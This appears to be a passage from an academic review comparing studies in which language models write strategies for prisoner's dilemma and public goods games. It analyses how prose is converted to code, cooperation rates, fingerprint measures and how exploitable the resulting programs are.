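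Willis and colleagues (2026) printed a program with ambiguous wording, the one closest to the average of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's collective strategies for the public goods game. According to the comment at the top of the code, the program defects if "the number of cooperators" in the previous round falls below a threshold, which is two in a four-player game. The code counts only the other players, so if the program and one other player cooperated, it counts one cooperator and defects. The corresponding program from GPT-5.4 Mini includes itself in the count.

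The stricter rule in Gemini's code may not be a mistake, but a user who read only the comment could easily expect a more cooperative program than the one that plays. Willis and colleagues see the prose description as a safeguard because people can inspect it before letting the program act for them, but this is useful only if the code matches the description.

### Who should convert the prose

The four studies that use this procedure have handled conversion in different ways.

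| Study | Models that wrote strategies | Converter | When code failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, January 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o for both | Repair by hand, or a new strategy |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | Each provider's own model | Regeneration |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Each model for its own prose | New code from the same prose |
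| Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 Mini for all | Regeneration |

The August study, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), compares models from four Chinese laboratories. It presents the fixed converter as a correction to earlier work, including the 2025 study, where it says each provider's own model converted the strategies. But Willis and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that they used GPT-4o to convert "the natural language strategies for all LLMs" because they were not assessing coding ability. A short conference version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), fits either account because it covers only GPT-4o's strategies, which GPT-4o also converted.

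If the 2025 paper describes its procedure correctly, the May study departed from the original design and the August study returned to it. Zúñiga Bolívar, however, describes the May protocol as identical to the 2025 one. The change affects comparisons between older and newer models, because GPT-4o converted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, while Anthropic's own model converted Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A difference between the two sets of programs could therefore come from the strategies, the converter, or both.

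When the same model converts every strategy from prose into code, differences in the writers' coding ability cannot affect the results. For example, Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their own running score with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. GPT-4o converted both sets, so this difference almost certainly came from the prose.

A shared converter can still affect some writers more than others. If it always restarts the punishment count when the prose doesn't specify whether to, it will make only vague strategies harsher. A model that writes vaguely would then look more aggressive than it is. GPT-4o may also have converted its own prose more accurately than Claude's. GPT-5.4 Mini was a better choice in this respect because it was not among the models compared in August.

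Having each model convert its own prose into code is the most realistic of the designs for predicting what a deployed model would do, because a person who asks a model to act on their behalf will get whatever code it writes, including its mistakes. For this reason, Willis and colleagues (2026) kept programs with faulty logic as long as they ran. They argue that writing the prose first still reduces the influence of coding skill, since the model commits to a strategy before it thinks about implementation. But some of that influence remains because the tournament scores the code. This makes the design the least informative for finding out which model has the more cooperative disposition, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledged about the May results.

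A stronger design would have every model convert all the strategies into code, including its own. With four models and 75 strategies each, this would take 1,200 conversions for one prompt style. If one model's strategies remained the most aggressive regardless of which model converted them, the cause would have to be its written descriptions. Having the same model convert each description several times would also show how much the code varies by chance. None of the four studies did either on this scale.

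### Replacing eight programs out of 75

Zúñiga Bolívar ran a smaller check, planned before the results were known. DeepSeek V4 again converted eight randomly chosen strategies from the 75 in each set, while the other 67 programs stayed the same. Zúñiga Bolívar then repeated the main simulation, a Moran process, which copies high-scoring players over others until only one attitude remains. The result of interest is the share of 500 runs that end with only aggressive players.

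That share changed by at most four percentage points. Under the Default prompt, it rose from 9% to 13% for DeepSeek's strategies and from 8% to 10% for GLM's. It stayed at 1% for Qwen's and 2% for Kimi's. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the differences between the laboratories do not depend on the converter.

The check is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Two randomly paired programs have about an 80% chance of including none of the eight, so most matches were the same as before. Even if the new converter had greatly altered those eight programs, the overall results could have changed only a little. Converting all 75 again might have produced a much larger shift, or none, since the four-point change for DeepSeek is only about twice its standard error. That change was the largest of the four, and it occurred where the new converter and the writer came from the same laboratory. This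 could easily be a coincidence, but it is the kind of effect that the fixed converter was supposed to rule out.

In the check, changing eight programs was enough to switch the most frequent winner between the cooperative and neutral attitudes in five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. The two attitudes were nearly tied in all five, so Zúñiga Bolívar treats their order as uncertain.

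### Which program is the model's strategy?

The 25 programs for each attitude are only a sample of those the model might write, even with a perfect converter. Willis and colleagues represent each attitude with a player that picks one of that attitude's 25 programs at random before each match, as if the user had asked for a new strategy each time.

Such a player has a strategy in the sense of a probability of cooperating after every history, but it may not resemble any of the programs. Suppose 15 of the 25 programs are tit-for-tat and ten always defect. The player cooperates in the first round with probability 0.6. If it does cooperate, it must have picked tit-for-tat, so after mutual cooperation in round 1 it will certainly cooperate in round 2. In general, the probability of cooperating after a history $h$ is

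$$\bar\sigma(h) = \frac{\sum_i q_i(h)\,\sigma_i(h)}{\sum_i q_i(h)},$$

where $\sigma_i(h)$ is the probability that program $i$ cooperates after $h$, and $q_i(h)$ is the probability that program $i$ would have made all of the player's earlier moves in $h$. A player that chose each move with a 60% chance of cooperation would be just as likely to cooperate in the first round, but it would play a completely different match.

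An average over the programs can therefore mislead, and so can a single typical program. In 2026, Willis and colleagues printed the program nearest the average of each set, which is useful as an illustration. But in the example with 15 and ten programs, a typical program would be tit-for-tat, and a reader who saw only that program would not learn that two in five of the model's strategies never cooperate.

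How much this matters depends on how varied the programs are. Zúñiga Bolívar measured variety by sorting the 25 programs for each attitude into ten equal bands by cooperation rate and computing the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of programs in band $i$. This is 0 if all the programs fall in one band and about 2.3 if they are spread evenly over all ten. Averaged over the three attitudes, it was 0 for Qwen3-Max under Default and 1.69 for GLM-5.1 under Refine.

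Programs can differ and still have an entropy of 0. Qwen's cooperative programs always cooperated with each other, and they cooperated in about one round per 1,000 against its aggressive programs, which never cooperated. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, would both produce these figures.

In 2026, Willis and colleagues used a more sensitive method. They gave each program every possible history of opponents' play in a four-player game of seven rounds and recorded how often it cooperated next. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, so there are $1 + 4 + \dots + 4^6 = 5{,}461$ histories. They tested each history 30 times because some programs randomise. This resembles state-by-state elicitation, except that the researchers tested the program instead of the model.

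The number of programs also limits how precisely a study can measure a model's behavior. If five of 25 programs open with defection, the true share for that model and prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. In 2026, Willis and colleagues generated 512 programs for each model, attitude and game. With that many, an observed share of 20% would be accurate to within about four points.

More matches between the same 25 programs do not narrow this range. The standard error of about 2.2 percentage points that Zúñiga Bolívar reports for 500 simulated runs covers only chance events within the simulation. It leaves out the chance that the model would have written different programs, which is why the May paper limits its conclusions to the sets it used. New sets would have cost little. Generating 1,800 strategies for the August study cost Zúñiga Bolívar $39.90, so at the same average price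 another 75 would have cost less than two dollars.

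## How cooperative the written strategies are

Running a program and counting its cooperative moves is an imperfect measure of how cooperative it is, because the count depends on the opponents, sometimes more than on the program itself.

### Four measures

The cooperation rate is the share of a program's moves that are cooperative against a stated set of opponents. A researcher can also record the program's first move and check whether the program is nice, meaning that it never defects first. A fourth measure is the program's response to defection, which covers how soon it retaliates, for how long, and what makes it cooperate again. Researchers can't measure this response in a match between two nice programs, because neither defects.

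A single overall cooperation rate is especially misleading for reciprocal strategies. In 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 1,000 times with an opponent that always cooperates and once with an opponent that always defects. If a share $d$ of its opponents always defect and the rest are nice, its overall rate is

$$(1-d) + \frac{d}{1000}.$$

Tit-for-tat cooperates about 90% of the time when a tenth of its opponents are defectors and about 10% of the time when nine tenths are. A program that chose every move by a coin flip would cooperate 50% of the time in both cases, so it would look less cooperative than tit-for-tat in the first and much more cooperative in the second.

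GPT-4o's programs in the 2025 study cooperated on about 62% of moves, averaged over all pairings of attitudes. Knight and colleagues found the same rate when the strategies in the Axelrod-Python library played each other, but the match is a coincidence, because researchers in the language model studies decide how many of the programs are aggressive. In the 2025 study, they requested that a third of GPT-4o's programs be aggressive, and the other two thirds cooperated with each other about 99% of the time.

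### Cooperation rates for ten models

Separate rates for each pairing of attitudes are more informative. The table gives these rates for the models that Willis and colleagues tested in 2025 and the eight that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in the two follow-up studies. All figures are percentages for the Default prompt style without noise. "A with C" is the rate at which aggressive programs cooperated when playing cooperative ones, and N stands for neutral.

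| Model | A with A | A with C | C with A | N with A | C with C | N with N | Both cooperate, A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 26 | 37 | 42 | 100 | 99 | ≈ 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 15 | ≈ 15 | ≈ 17 | ≈ 99 | ≈ 99 | ≈ 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
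| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 28 | 37 | 37 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28 | 32 | 33 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 18 |

The approximate figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative and neutral programs were calculated from the published scores. Two players' scores differ by 5 points in a round where only one cooperates and are equal in every other round, so the gap between their average scores is five times the gap between their cooperation rates.

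The last column also combines published rates and scores. If $\bar p$ is the average cooperation rate of the two sides and $\bar u$ is their average score per round, both sides cooperate in a share

$$1 + 3\bar p - \bar u$$

of rounds. The expression equals 1 for a round of mutual cooperation and 0 for any other round.

### Neutral programs are almost cooperative ones

Programs that the models wrote in response to a neutral request behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Against aggressive opponents, the two sets' cooperation rates differed by no more than about five percentage points, and GPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated more than its cooperative ones. When neutral programs played each other, those from nine of the ten models cooperated at least 98% of the time.

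GPT-5.4 Mini is the exception, at 88%, but one or two unusual programs could explain this. Its neutral programs cooperated on 94% of moves with cooperative opponents. Suppose that 6% of the 25 neutral programs, or one or two of them, always end up in mutual defection and the others always cooperate with each other. Two random neutral programs would then cooperate about $0.94 \times 0.94 = 88\%$ of the time, as reported.

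The finding is less certain for other prompt styles. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticised and rewrote its strategies, its neutral programs averaged 2.50 points a round against each other, so they cooperated on at most 75% of moves, compared with at most 93% for its cooperative programs. GPT-4o's neutral and cooperative programs remained nearly identical after the same process.

Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either cannot distinguish the two attitudes in this game or lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral. A simpler possibility is that the models write what they consider a good strategy, because the instruction to be neutral doesn't specify much about how to play. In a match of 1,000 rounds, a good strategy usually cooperates with anyone who reciprocates.

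### Cooperative programs retaliate

At least when playing each other, almost all the cooperative programs must have been nice, meaning they never defected first. Their cooperation rate of 100.0% over 1,000 rounds allows fewer than one defection every two matches. Willis and colleagues also describe the cooperative and neutral programs of 2025 as opening with cooperation and then broadly following tit-for-tat.

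But the cooperative programs were not generous to aggressive ones. For six of the eight newer models, they cooperated with aggressive programs just 0.1 percentage points more often than the aggressive programs cooperated with them, a difference of one move in a 1,000-round match. Tit-for-tat produces exactly this difference if its opponent defects in the last round, because it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. A single always-cooperate program among Qwen3-Max's 25 cooperative programs would have raised their cooperation rate against aggressive programs from 0.1% to about 4%.

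DeepSeek V4 Pro's cooperative programs were more lenient, with a difference of nine points, and GPT-4o's difference was 11 points. These differences could come from a few very forgiving programs or many slightly more lenient ones.

Noise tests forgiveness better because it introduces defections between programs that would otherwise never defect. If each move has a 10% chance of being switched, two programs that always try to cooperate succeed on 90% of moves, while two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate on only 50% because each accident starts a cycle of retaliation. The cooperative programs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked almost perfectly cooperative without noise, but the scores from the 2025 study imply that, with noise, GPT-4o's cooperated with each other on at most 77% of moves and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on at most 49%.

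### Aggressive can mean almost anything

When asked for aggressive strategies, the models wrote programs that differed widely in how often they cooperated. Qwen3-Max's aggressive programs never cooperated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated on 41% of moves with each other and 63% with cooperative programs. Models from the same developer can also differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs cooperated less than 10% of the time. Some of the differences among the models in the May study may come from their different converters.

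Matches with similar cooperation rates can play out quite differently, as the last column of the table shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs cooperated on 30% of moves against cooperative opponents, and GLM-5.1's on 32%. But when each model's aggressive programs played its cooperative ones, both sides cooperated in 18% of rounds for GLM and almost none for Claude. In Claude's matches, exactly one side cooperated in 59% of rounds, and both defected in nearly all the others.

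Claude's figures could come from a mixture of 15 programs that defect first and then copy the opponent, and ten that always defect. When a program that defects first and then copies meets tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, so each cooperates half the time but never in the same round. Averaging in the ten constant defectors gives a cooperation rate of 30%. Against each other, all 25 would defect in every round, as Claude's aggressive programs did. Kimi K2.5's figures fit nearly the same description. These programs' 30% is therefore better understood as alternating retaliation than as partial cooperation.

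Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs cooperated more with each other (21%) than with cooperative opponents (15%). Willis and colleagues noticed that some of these programs tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs showed the reverse pattern and never cooperated with each other, although Zúñiga Bolívar describes them as closely mirroring the older model's.

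Zúñiga Bolívar measures how clearly a model separates the attitudes by subtracting the aggressive programs' average cooperation rate from the cooperative programs' average. Qwen3-Max has the largest difference under Default, 0.67. This is practically the maximum for cooperative programs that reciprocate, because a third of the field is aggressive and they defect against that third. The measure therefore also depends on the field. A set of always-cooperate programs could reach 1.

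| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

For all eight models, the difference between aggressive and cooperative programs was smaller under Refine than under Default. It shrank most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose aggressive programs became much more like its cooperative ones after one round of self-criticism. So how readily a model writes an uncooperative program depends on the prompt style as well as the attitude the prompt requests.

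### Running a program on every history

In 2026, Willis and colleagues tested each program on all 5,461 histories of a seven-round, four-player game, so they didn't have to choose a set of opponents. A program's fingerprint is the list of its cooperation rates, one per history, and its overall cooperation rate is the average of that list.

For the public goods game, the typical programs that Willis and colleagues printed show how this works. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical "collective" program opens with cooperation and continues if at least two of its three opponents cooperated in the previous round. If only one did, it cooperates with probability 0.7, and if none did, with probability 0.25. Each of the four possible counts appears equally often among the histories, so its average is

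$$\frac{0.25 + 0.7 + 1 + 1}{4} \approx 74\%.$$

GPT-5.4 Mini's typical program cooperates if at least two of the four players, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. It averages about 67%.

The method gives every history equal weight, so its results don't depend on which opponents a program happens to meet. But this is equivalent to playing against artificial groups in which zero, one, two or three cooperators are equally likely in each round, regardless of what happened before. Real opponents often respond to the program, and groups that sustain full cooperation would never produce most of these histories.

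Weighting the histories equally also makes the seventh and last round count for 75% of the average, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories come just before it. A program that always cooperated in the first six rounds and always defected in the seventh would have a cooperation rate of only 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's typical collective program cooperates after half of the histories in rounds two to six but only a quarter of those in round seven, for an average of 31% across all these histories. This average is 36 percentage points below that of GPT-5.4 Mini's typical program, and the last round accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap. Averaging within each round first, and then across rounds, would be a fairer measure of cooperativeness over a whole game.

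### The fingerprint results

Willis and colleagues tested 512 programs per model and attitude in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common-pool game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows, and cooperating means harvesting less. The table below shows average cooperation rates, with standard errors of two percentage points or less. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the collective programs.

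| Game | Model | Collective | Selfish | Separation | Diversity | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.3, 0.7 | 3.8, 3.4 |
| Public goods | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 0.9 | 1.3, 0.6 | 3.1, 4.6 |
| Public goods | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.3, 0.8 | 4.5, 4.0 |
| Collective risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% | 1.7 | 1.1, 1.2 | 3.7, 4.9 |
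| Collective risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% | 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 | 4.6, 4.7 |
| Collective risk | GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% | 2.0 | 0.7, 1.2 | 3.1, 3.6 |
| Common pool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% | 0.7 | 1.5, 1.2 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| Common pool | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% | 0.6 | 1.4, 0.9 | 2.7, 3.8 |
| Common pool | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% | 1.4 | 1.4, 1.0 | 2.2, 3.5 |

Separation is the distance between the average collective fingerprint $\bar x_C$ and the average selfish one $\bar x_S$, relative to the typical spread within the sets:

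$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \bar x_C - \bar x_S \rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the pooled covariance of the two sets. At $\Delta = 1$, the two averages are as far apart as a program typically is from the average of its own set. Gemini has the lowest separation in all three games. A user who asked it for a collective strategy instead of a selfish one would, on average, see less of a change.

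Diversity is the average distance between two programs from the same set, divided by the distance expected between two lists of random numbers from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1 because most programs give definite answers, which can be further apart than random numbers usually are. If two programs without randomness disagree on a share $d$ of histories, their diversity is $\sqrt{6d}$. A diversity of 1.3 therefore means they disagree on about 28% of histories, and 0.7 means about 8%.

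The last column uses the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variation along each independent direction in which the fingerprints differ. If the variation were spread equally over $k$ directions, PR would be $k$. Most sets have values between two and five, so a handful of differences account for most of the variety among 512 programs. The values are mostly lower in the common-pool game, apparently because programs there look mainly at the remaining stock and pay less attention to what other players did.

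Willis and colleagues also looked for the directions in which all the fingerprints differ most. The first direction accounts for 61% of the variation and roughly follows the cooperation rate. The second accounts for 9% and distinguishes programs that cooperate after others have cooperated from those that cooperate after others have defected. A program that cooperates when at least two opponents just cooperated has almost the same average cooperation rate as one that cooperates when at least two just defected, but only the first rewards cooperation.

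A higher cooperation rate isn't always better for the group. In the collective-risk game, contributions are wasted once half the players have contributed, so GPT-5.4 Mini's 91% cooperation rate is more than the group needs if everyone plays that way. In the common-pool game, Claude's selfish programs harvested heavily at first and held back more in later rounds, probably because the stock was running low. Their 28% cooperation rate may reflect concern for their own future harvests.

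This study had no neutral attitude, so it cannot show whether the cooperative default extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Adding neutral programs for the same three games would be simple.

### Newer models

The written-strategy studies do not include GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 or GLM 5.3, and several of the models they cover are smaller versions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini. Other studies have tested cooperation in these newer models by different methods. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 choose between options that trade their own credits, preferred tasks or continued operation against another model's. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when its actions were public. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and three other models play a collective-risk game one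 round at a time.

Neither experiment produces a program that could go into the tables above. A model that values another's credits might still write a program that retaliates harshly, and a model that contributes every round might write one that defects in the last round.

### Where the cooperative default comes from

Willis and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models may cooperate by default because of alignment training, which adjusts a model to fit human values after its initial training. Zúñiga Bolívar offers a similar explanation for the stability between Claude versions, but acknowledges that the models may have learned from similar texts about game theory.

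Those texts contain plenty of reciprocal strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) lists retaliatory strategies, which cooperate until the opponent defects, among the most popular. Models also draw on this literature without an explicit cue. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the moves are named after colours, but one model still explained its choice as "following a tit-for-tat strategy".

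The literature also explains the form of the cooperation better than alignment training does. If alignment training had simply made models kind, some of their cooperative programs should keep cooperating with a persistent defector, but Qwen3-Max's did not. Fontana and colleagues found something closer to kindness in turn-by-turn play, where GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resembled the always-cooperate strategy when the opponent cooperated more than half the time. Those models are old, though, and were choosing moves instead of writing strategies.

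*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against alignment training as the source of cooperation. It compares the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has learned only to continue text, with the version that Meta then trained to follow instructions. The method converts the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of its move. In the base model, the tendency to cooperate passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and persisted to the end. The instruction-trained version shifted towards defection in its final layer. At least in this model, the later training restrained a tendency to cooperate that was already there.

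This is good evidence about how one small model chooses a move, but writing a program relies on different knowledge. A base model might favour the word for cooperation because that word is common in friendly text, even if the model has learned nothing about how a strategy should respond to defection.

*M-CARE* (2026) also reports large differences among small models. Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B each played ten matches with mutual cooperation in every round, while Llama 3.1 8B achieved it in only 52.8% of rounds. These differences are hard to explain if any exposure to human text makes models cooperate by default, unless later training can weaken that default, as it apparently did in Llama-3-8B.

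Cooperating by default could also be competent play, since reciprocity earns more than constant defection in a long match with reciprocal opponents. But some models cooperate even when reciprocity cannot work. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated on 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. These models did not adjust to the value of a lasting relationship as people did.

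On balance, the best explanation for the written programs is that the models were trained on game theory literature full of tit-for-tat. Cooperative and neutral programs looked nearly the same across models from seven laboratories, and these models presumably differ more in their alignment training than in the game theory they were trained on. Their aggressive programs varied much more, and alignment training may have a larger influence on those. This evidence is indirect, since all seven laboratories train their models to be helpful and to avoid harm.

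Comparing programs written by a base model and its instruction-trained version could settle much of the question. Base models don't reliably follow requests, but they can complete a file that already contains the rules of the game and the first line of a function called "strategy". The trained version would complete the same file. If the base model's programs opened with cooperation and retaliated as often as the trained version's, alignment training could not be the source of the default.

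Asking models to write a neutral program for a different game would help separate the remaining explanations. In this game, the partner would change every round and never learn about earlier play. A model copying the literature might still write tit-for-tat, which would punish each new partner for what the previous one did. A model with a general preference for kindness would write a program that always cooperates, and a model reasoning from the payoffs would write one that always defects.

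## How exploitable the written strategies are

Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain, and how much the program can lose, when the opponent plays the best possible reply. An opponent that knows which rule it faces can take points from tit-for-two-tats for the whole match but cannot do this to tit-for-tat, even though the two programs have identical cooperation rates against opponents that never defect first.

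### The best reply and what it costs

Let $u(\tau,\sigma)$ be the average points per round that strategy $\tau$ earns against strategy $\sigma$ in a very long match. The best reply $\tau^*$ is the strategy that earns the most against $\sigma$. Two cooperators earn 3 each, which gives a natural benchmark:

$$\text{gain} = u(\tau^*,\sigma) - 3, \qquad \text{loss} = 3 - u(\sigma,\tau^*), \qquad \text{gap} = u(\tau^*,\sigma) - u(\sigma,\tau^*).$$

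The gap equals the gain plus the loss. If several best replies tie, the table below uses the one that causes the program the largest loss.

| Program | Best reply | Opponent earns | Program earns | Gain | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternate defection and cooperation | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Forgiver | Always defect | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
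| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-two-tats earns 5 and 3 points in turn, while tit-for-two-tats earns 0 and 3. TESTER did this in Axelrod's second tournament.

Constant defection hurts Forgiver in a different way, by lowering its score without raising the opponent's. Forgiver responds by alternating between cooperating and defecting, so the opponent earns 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, the same as the opponent would have earned by cooperating. An opponent written only to maximize its own score therefore has no reason to defect, but one that defects to hurt Forgiver, or because of a bug, leaves Forgiver with five sixths fewer points than mutual cooperation would.

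A program that always defects can't be exploited, but it earns only 1 point a round against an opponent that plays the best reply to it. Low exploitability is therefore of little use unless the program can also cooperate.

If the last round is known, an opponent can gain 2 more points by defecting in that round against any program that is still cooperating. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds 2 points to 3,000, and the long-run averages do not reflect it.

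### Finding the best reply

If a program has a short memory, a researcher can find the best reply to it exactly. Tit-for-two-tats has three states: the opponent has just cooperated, has defected once, or has defected at least twice in a row. Each move by the opponent determines the opponent's score for that round and the program's next state. In a long match, the opponent does best by repeating the cycle of states with the highest average score per round.

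| Moves the opponent repeats | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 3 | 4 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 |
| Defect | 1, after the first two rounds | 1 |

For programs that randomise, the researcher has to average over the possible paths. Pal and colleagues did this for their memory-one vectors, which they had assembled from the models' answers to separate questions. Let $w$ again be the chance of another round, $v_0$ the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the first round, and $g = (3, 0, 5, 1)$ the payoffs for those outcomes. Let $M$ be the table of probabilities that each outcome leads to each other outcome in the next round. The average payoff per round is then

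$$(1-w)\,v_0\,(I - wM)^{-1}g,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the rounds, weighting each by the chance that the match lasts that long.

Pal and colleagues used a theorem by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený to reduce the infinitely many possible opponents to a finite set. The theorem implies that an opponent gains nothing by randomising or by remembering more rounds than the strategy it faces. This leaves $2^5 = 32$ opponents to check for a memory-one strategy and $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, for a strategy that remembers two rounds.

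Counters and running scores make the problem harder, though not always impossible. For example, a program might defect whenever its opponent is more than 20 points ahead and cooperate otherwise. The opponent can defect four times and lead by exactly 20. A fifth defection would trigger retaliation, so the opponent should save it for the last round. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the opponent earns 3,010 points and the program 2,985. The program would be badly exploitable without the score check, which limits its loss to 15 points compared with mutual cooperation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs often compared scores in this way, which may have protected some of them.

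The program in that example tracks one number. A program might also monitor the opponent's cooperation rate and look for repeating patterns in its moves, which makes the number of states roughly the product of the possibilities for each. When there are too many states to check, a researcher can only try many opponents and keep the one that exploits the program most. This shows that the program is at least that exploitable, so a search that finds no successful opponent doesn't prove the program is safe.

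Neither Willis and colleagues nor Zúñiga Bolívar searched for best replies in their studies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and no published study appears to have searched for best replies to programs that language models wrote. Harper and colleagues automatically tuned strategies to score well against a whole library of opponents, and the same kind of search could target one written program, or all 25 that a model wrote for one attitude.

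The second target would be harder to exploit because the opponent would first have to work out which of the 25 programs it faced, and it could do so only by watching how the program responds. A test defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good. Best replies to single programs therefore overstate what an opponent could achieve without knowing the program in advance. The opponent could still prepare by asking the same model for more strategies and practising against them.

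### Nash strategies, partners and rivals

Game theorists have names for strategies that resist exploitation in particular ways. A strategy is a Nash strategy if no opponent earns more against it than its own copy does:

$$u(\sigma,\sigma) \ge u(\tau,\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

A partner is a Nash strategy that earns the full 3 points a round against a copy of itself, so no opponent can score higher against it than that copy does. A rival never earns less than its opponent, whichever strategy it faces.

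Always defect is a rival and a Nash strategy but not a partner. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival in a match that never ends, because it can fall at most 5 points behind, which doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. Forgiver is a partner in such a match but not a rival. Always cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival.

Pal and colleagues classified the five models' vectors for a match that never ends and for one with a 1% chance of ending after each round. For each vector that was not a Nash strategy, they also drew a million random memory-one opponents and counted how many earned more against it than a copy of it did. The last two columns, calculated from the vectors, give the long-run points per round against an opponent that always defects.

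| Model | Never ends | 1% chance of ending | Random opponents that do better than the copy | Constant defector earns | Vector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Partner | Not Nash | 2.01% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partner | Not Nash | Under 0.01% | 2.18 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | Partner and rival | Partner | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Partner | Not Nash | 0.82% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
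| Llama 3.3 70B | Partner | Partner | None | 2.72 | 0.57 |

Claude's vector is Forgiver, and a single point decides its classification. With a chance $w$ of another round, a constant defector collects $5 + w + 5w^2 + w^3 + \dots$ against it, compared with $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots$ for a cooperator. The difference is

$$\frac{5+w}{1-w^2} - \frac{3}{1-w} = \frac{2}{1+w}.$$

At $w = 0.99$ this gain is 1.005 points in a match that lasts 100 rounds on average. The defector comes out ahead because it scores its 5 before its 1, and the match may end between them. Forgiver earns about 50 points instead of 300. It loses about the same amount per round whether or not the match can end, so the change from "partner" to "not Nash" is a very poor guide to how well it protects a user.

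Gemini's vector fails for another reason. It sometimes opens with defection, and two copies then take a while to establish cooperation. An opponent that restores cooperation faster earns slightly more against the vector than a copy does.

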